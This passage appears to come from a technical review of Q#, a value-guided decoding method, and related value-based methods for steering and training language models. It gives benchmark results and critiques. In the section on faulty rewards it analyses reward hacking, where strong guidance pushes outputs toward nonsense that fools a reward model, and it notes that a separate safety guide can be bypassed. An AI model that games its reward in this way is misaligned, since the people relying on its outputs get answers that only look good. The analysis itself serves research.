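| One round, Q-type guide instead of V-type | 81.4 | 66.4 |
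| One round, training only on the switching point | 80.5 | 64.5 |

The scores are well above those on the test questions, so only the differences within a column are informative. The largest gain, 1.8 points on GSM8K and 2.9 on MATH, comes from training on every token after the switch to the reference model. These examples are not independent, since they come from the same answers, but the extra data evidently outweigh that drawback. GSM8K has about 750 validation questions, so a one-point difference could be chance, although every change moved the scores on both datasets in the same direction.

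Cross-entropy and the second round together add 2.1 and 3.1 points, about as much as Q#'s largest lead over CD on the test questions. Mudgal et al. and Han et al. designed CD to use squared error on a fixed dataset. If the baseline kept that design, better training of the guide could explain the whole lead in accuracy, with no contribution from the optimal regularized Q-function.

### Larger models and finished answers

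A small guide can also help a much larger model. On MATH-500, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters scored 60.6% alone, 63.1% with the 1-billion-parameter guide and 64.1% with a 3-billion-parameter guide. Its maj1@8 rose from 69.0% to 72.5% with the smaller guide and 72.7% with the larger. The older Llama 3 70B gained only about one point in pass@1, and its maj1@8 fell slightly. Zhou and colleagues suggest that guidance made its answers more varied, which helps on hard problems but makes correct answers to easier ones less consistent.

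The paper also points out that the guided 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 reaches 60.1% by majority vote, close to the 60.6% of the unguided 70-billion-parameter model. However, the vote takes eight answers per problem, and the smaller model already reaches 57.0% by majority vote without a guide.

The guide can also score a finished answer in a single pass by estimating the value of the token that ends the text. Zhou and colleagues used these scores to weight the votes among eight answers. For unguided answers, this raised accuracy from 85.8% to 88.5% for Llama 3 on GSM8K, and from 57.0% to 59.2% for Llama 3.1 on MATH-500. With guided answers, the weighted vote reached 89.2% and 60.6%. A user who generates eight answers can therefore get most of the benefit by scoring them at the end, which takes one pass of the guide per answer instead of one per token.

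Picking the highest-scoring answer on MATH-500 gave a correct result 54.0% of the time, whether or not the answers were guided. Ordinary majority voting did better. The guide often fails to identify a correct solution, even a complete one.

### Dependence on the reward

In these experiments the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, so it can favour solutions with faulty steps. In one published example, the guided model must find the distance between the foci of a hyperbola. It uses the equation for a hyperbola that opens up and down, although this one opens sideways. Substituting the given point gives −1/b² = 1, which has no solution, but the model drops the minus sign and gets the correct distance, 2√5.

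The method also needs a reliable reward. Bobbili and colleagues tested Q# on GSM8K using a reward model trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers instead of the correctness labels. Its pass@1 was 67.2%, below the 69.1% of unguided Llama 3, and its maj1@8 fell from 85.8% to 78.1%. With one round of training and half the data for the reward model, pass@1 dropped to 49.9%. When they used Q# to guide a small model to continue film reviews in a positive tone, the average sentiment score rose from −0.52 to 0.22 with the true reward, but only to −0.44 with a learned one.

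### How close the guide comes to the optimum

The exact solution provides a standard for judging the learned guide. If the reference model solves a problem with probability p, perfect guidance would solve it with probability

p · exp(1/η) / ( p · exp(1/η) + 1 − p )

At η = 0.1, the success rate would be 96% on a problem that the reference model solves once in 1,000 tries, and above 99% on one that it solves once in 100 tries.

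The weighted votes show the minimum number of problems this covers. A vote can only select a correct answer that appears among the eight samples, so unguided Llama 3.1 must have solved at least 59.2% of the MATH-500 problems once or more in eight tries. Its success rate on almost all of these must be above one in 1,000, because eight tries at a harder problem would produce a correct answer less than 1% of the time. Perfect guidance would therefore score at least 56% with a single answer. The learned guide raised the score from 43.9% to 46.7%, less than a quarter of the possible gain. For Llama 3 on GSM8K, the same calculation gives at least 84% for perfect guidance, compared with 78.4% for Q#.

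Part of the shortfall probably comes from the training data. If the reference model solves a question once in 1,000 tries, there is a 98% chance that all 16 of its first-round answers are wrong, and the filter then discards the question. So the guide learns almost nothing from the hard problems on which exact guidance would help most. The guide's size may matter too, since the 3-billion-parameter guide did one point better than the smaller one on Llama 3.1 70B, though that is a small difference.

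## From May 2025: the same value function in search, weight training and control

In the mathematics experiments, scoring finished answers gave most of the benefit of guiding every token, with much less computation. Three months after Q#, members of the same group published two methods that used the same value function in other ways.

### Scoring blocks instead of tokens

In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) turned to reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens of working before they answer. All seven authors had worked on Q#. They used small models that the Chinese company DeepSeek had derived from its large reasoning model R1, with answers of up to 16,384 tokens.

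As in Q#, one fixed model finishes every training text, regardless of what wrote the beginning. For each of about 50,000 problems, models of four sizes wrote a total of 14 solutions. Wang and colleagues cut each solution at four random points and had the model with 1.5 billion parameters finish it. They dropped the roughly 10% of problems on which all 56 attempts failed, which left 2.5 million labelled solutions. A value model, also with 1.5 billion parameters, then learned to predict whether a partial solution would end in a right answer, a wrong answer or no answer within the length limit.

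The search has a budget of N, meaning that it generates about as much text as N complete answers:

1. The generator writes N blocks of 4,096 tokens each.
2. The value model scores every block, and the search keeps the better half.
3. The generator continues each surviving text in two different ways, and the scoring repeats until the answers are complete.
4. The finished answers vote, each with a weight equal to its final score.

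With larger budgets, several smaller searches run independently, which keeps the answers varied, and their results go into one vote. Q# and CD rank the blocks in the same order here because, with a 0-or-1 reward, the optimal regularized value used by Q# rises whenever the success probability used by CD does.

Wang and colleagues estimate that scoring takes 0.024% as much computation as generation when both models have 1.5 billion parameters. That figure is far too low, because they count each of the four scorings per answer as if it involved a single token. The value model is a separate network and has to process every token in the block, so it does about as much arithmetic as a generator of its own size, or about a tenth as much as a generator with 14 billion parameters. Scoring is still much faster than generation, because a network can process a whole block in parallel. It takes about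 a twentieth of the arithmetic of a guide that scores 20 candidates for every token.

The test consisted of the 2024 and 2025 editions of two American high-school contests, AIME and HMMT, with 30 problems each. Average accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Generator | Budget | One answer | Majority vote | Value-guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 256 | 19.4 | 39.7 | 45.7 |
| 7 billion | 128 | 38.2 | 50.5 | 56.4 |
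| 14 billion | 64 | 49.8 | 59.6 | 61.0 |

(The abstract gives a budget of 64 for the 45.7%, but the results table and the main text give 256.) With the smallest generator, a weighted vote among complete answers reached 43.2% without any search. So 3.5 of the six points gained over majority voting came from scoring at the end, and 2.5 came from the search. The same search did worse with randomly chosen blocks, so the choice of blocks mattered. But the comparison favors both methods that use the value model, because majority voting could have had about twice as many answers for the same amount of computation.

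With the largest generator the overall gain was small, and on AIME 2025 the search scored 59.6% against 67.0% for majority voting, a difference of about two problems in 30. Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger model's reasoning differs too much from the smallest model's completions, on which the value model was trained. Another problem is that the value model estimates whether the smallest model would succeed from a given point, so the search can discard a good start that only a stronger model could finish.

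They tried block sizes from 16 to 16,384 tokens. Accuracy was highest at 4,096 and fell with finer blocks. They write that guiding every token, as earlier methods including their own did, might be less effective because an imperfect value model "may introduce cascading errors". Rohatgi and colleagues described the same danger in theory. The search experiments did not include Q#, so they do not show how much such errors would affect it on long answers.

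The search also improved the results of a model already trained with PPO on the same problems, so a developer can combine guided search with weight training.

### Training the weights towards the same optimum

Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, went back to changing the weights. Three of the seven authors (Brantley, Zhaolin Gao and Sun) had worked on Q#. Their method, A\*-PO, estimates Z, the sum in the exact solution for whole answers that DPO and REBEL cancel out. The optimal value of a prompt is η ln Z, and the closed form behind Q# turns this into an average over answers from the reference model:

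V̂*(x) = η ln( (1/N) Σ_i exp( r(x, y_i) / η ) )

Here x is the prompt and y_1 to y_N are complete answers. Brantley and colleagues sample eight per prompt before training begins. They then have the model write one answer y at a time and adjust its weights to reduce

( η ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) − ( r(x, y) − V̂*(x) ) )²

With an exact V*, this loss is zero for the optimal policy, whichever answers are used to compute it. If two of the eight reference answers are right and η is 1/2, V̂* is 0.48, so the second bracket is 0.52 for a right answer and −0.48 for a wrong one. Training makes right answers more probable and wrong ones less probable, without needing a critic or a second answer for comparison.

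In practice, Brantley and colleagues use η = 1/2 in the first formula but η = 0.001 in the second. With these values, the right answer in the example would have to become e^520 times more probable, which is impossible, so the KL term hardly matters. The method is then close to REINFORCE with V̂* subtracted from the reward. Their convergence proof assumes a single η, so it does not cover this version.

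They compared the method with PPO, REBEL and GRPO, a common method that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. GRPO had only two answers per prompt, the smallest group that allows a comparison. For a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters trained on MATH, the results were:

| Method | MATH-500 accuracy (%) | Training time (hours) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 62.8 | – | – |
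| PPO | 74.4 | 20.5 | 0.133 |
| GRPO | 73.2 | 20.2 | 0.172 |
| REBEL | 74.6 | 14.7 | 0.124 |
| A\*-PO | 76.2 | 11.0 | 0.078 |

The lead in accuracy is about one standard error on 500 problems, and with smaller models A\*-PO scored within a point of PPO and GRPO. Its advantage in speed is more convincing. A\*-PO was the fastest method and had the lowest KL divergence at all three model sizes. On long reasoning texts, it took 49 hours to reach about the same accuracy as PPO did in 88 and GRPO in 90.

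One of their tests bears on whether the optimal regularized value is more useful than the plain average, which the Q# experiments left open. As η in the first formula grows, V̂* approaches the reference model's average reward, which CD uses. Accuracy on MATH-500 improved as η was lowered from infinity towards 1/8. This favours the optimal value as a baseline for training, but doesn't show that it is a better guide for choosing tokens.

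The theory improves on that of Q# in two ways. Its bound does not grow with the size of the vocabulary, because the true reward is available for every complete answer. It also requires only that the reference model have some chance of success from each prompt, while the bound for Q# depends on the reference model's chance of success from the worst partial text.

Both methods appeared in the same month and use the value function. The return to changing weights alters when the computation takes place. Guidance adds computation to every text, so a developer who serves millions of users with one fixed reward has good reason to train the weights. Guidance makes more sense when the reward or the steering strength has to change often.

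### Work by other groups

The survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) notes that value-based methods are not the main components of training frameworks for language models. Most of the later work related to Q# also uses value functions to train weights.

Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, store the value function in the language model itself. They define the value of a token as η times the log of the ratio between its new and old probabilities, plus a separate estimate of the value of the text so far. Fitting these values to observed rewards therefore changes the policy too. They proved that the updates match those of a modified PPO. On summarization and dialogue with 1-billion-parameter models, the method earned about the same reward as PPO. A language model judge preferred its answers, but the comparison used only 32 prompts per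 task at each setting. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also represents values through the model's own weights, to avoid training a separate value network.

*DVPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2025) cites Q# and also uses distributional learning. Its critic predicts a distribution of future reward for each token and, unlike the Q# model, trains partly on its own predictions for later tokens. Training narrows the lower tail to limit the damage from wrongly low rewards, and widens the upper tail to encourage exploration. A full distribution can help here because the rewards are graded and noisy, whereas in the Q# experiments a single probability was enough to describe the distribution. On dialogue tasks with a noisy reward model, average accuracy was 86.8% after DVPO, 85.2% after PPO and 28.8% after GRPO. The model scored 86.3% before this training,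 so DVPO's benefit was mostly in avoiding a loss of accuracy.

None of these experiments compares its method with Q#. Bobbili and colleagues ran Q# themselves, on star graphs and with learned rewards, but there is no known independent replication of its gains in mathematics with the original reward.

### Adjusting, replacing and removing the guide

Q# leaves the large model unchanged, so operators can alter the system's behaviour after training. The simplest way is to adjust η, because one trained guide works at many settings. If a model solves a problem 20% of the time, exact guidance would raise this to 40% at η = 1, 65% at η = 0.5 and 97% at η = 0.2. A CD guide works over a narrower range because its accuracy collapses at low η.

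Removing the guide restores the reference model exactly, though a developer who changes the weights can also restore it by keeping a copy of the old ones. The practical advantage of a separate guide is that one large model in memory can serve many users, each with a different guide or none. This separation is a weakness if the guide is a safeguard, because anyone who has the large model's weights can run it without the guide.

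Replacing a guide takes little compute compared with retraining the model it steers, since a guide with 1 billion parameters could improve a model with 70 billion. But each guide predicts how one reference model would finish a text, so a new reference model may need a new guide, as the AIME 2025 result suggests.

Q# also requires the large model's probabilities for the candidate tokens, which a company that sells access to a model may not provide. Block search needs only a model that can continue a partial answer.

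### When the reward is faulty

A guide steers towards whatever reward it has learned to predict. Suppose half of a model's answers are poor and get a score of 0, and nearly all the rest are good and get 1. One answer in 1,000 is nonsense that happens to fool the reward model and gets 2. The exact optimal policy then produces:

| η | Good answers | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 49.9% | 0.1% |
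| 1 | 73% | 0.4% |
| 0.3 | 92% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 77% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 2% | 98% |

Better optimization cannot prevent this, because the policy is already optimal for the reward it was given. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) analyse this rise and fall for best-of-n sampling and for exponential reweighting, the form of the policy that Q# approximates. They call the pattern inevitable for a broad class of methods, but their list of possible outcomes includes steady improvement. Where quality does peak, they propose using a sample of answers whose true quality is known to find the best setting. An adjustable η makes this correction easy if someone can measure the true quality.

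In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) observed the problem in a method that applies a reward model directly during decoding. Stronger guidance raised the reward, but GPT-4 judged the answers worse. Capping the reward helped. In the example above, a cap of 1 would keep the nonsense at one answer for every 499 good ones, however small η became. A 0-or-1 reward is already capped at 1. If a faulty checker accepts one bad answer for every three good ones, exact guidance preserves that ratio at every η. A learned guide may increase the share of bad answers if it overrates them.

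Weak steering also causes problems, because the KL penalty preserves the reference model's faults along with its abilities. In another of their examples, a model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user values the neutral answer at 2 and the slanted one at 1. At η = 1, the optimal policy still gives the slanted answer 77% of the time.

Training the weights does not avoid reward hacking either. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern across training and decoding methods. With guidance, though, an operator who notices the problem can immediately raise η or remove the guide.

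### Preference and safety rewards

Zhou and colleagues tested Q# only with rewards for correct answers. The closest evidence on human preferences and safety comes from *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026), in which Hu, Zhang and colleagues used rewards for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty. They state the same optimal rule as Q#, but train the guide so that its average prediction over an answer matches a reward model's score. This training does not yield the optimal regularized value.

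When the guide steered every token of a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, the average score rose from −6.5 to 16.3 on harmful requests and from 1.8 to 5.5 on ordinary instructions. The scores came from a second reward model in the same series as the one used for training, so the two may share faults. Hu and colleagues report the same relative trends with GPT-4o as the judge in the settings they checked.

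Results were usually best when the guide steered only the 20% to 80% of tokens where the large model's predictions were least certain, as measured by entropy. Strengthening the guidance sometimes made answers much less helpful when the guide steered every token, but did less harm when it steered selectively. This agrees with the finding that larger blocks work better in search, and both results suggest that Q# intervenes too often.

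With selective steering, however, the guide does not intervene at the point where a model confidently starts a harmful answer. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that tokens the model is certain about can still have large effects later.

### Blending guides for different people

Zhou and colleagues proposed blending several guides as a next step, to serve people with differing preferences, but did not test it. Changing the mixture would need no retraining, but averaging the guides' optimal values does not generally give the optimal value for the averaged reward.

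Suppose two people each score an answer 1 if they like it and 0 if they do not. After token C, half of the reference model's answers please only the first person and half please only the second. After token D, half please both and half please neither. For each person, the probability of success is 0.5 after either token, so at η = 0.1 each person's guide assigns both tokens a value of 0.93. The blended guide therefore scores C and D equally. But no answer after C can earn an average reward above 0.5, while the optimal value after D is 0.93.

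Averaging overrates tokens like C, after which different continuations please different people. A guide could avoid this error by learning the joint distribution of the two rewards, including how often one answer pleases both people. It could then compute the right value for any mixture without retraining, but it would need training answers with both people's scores.
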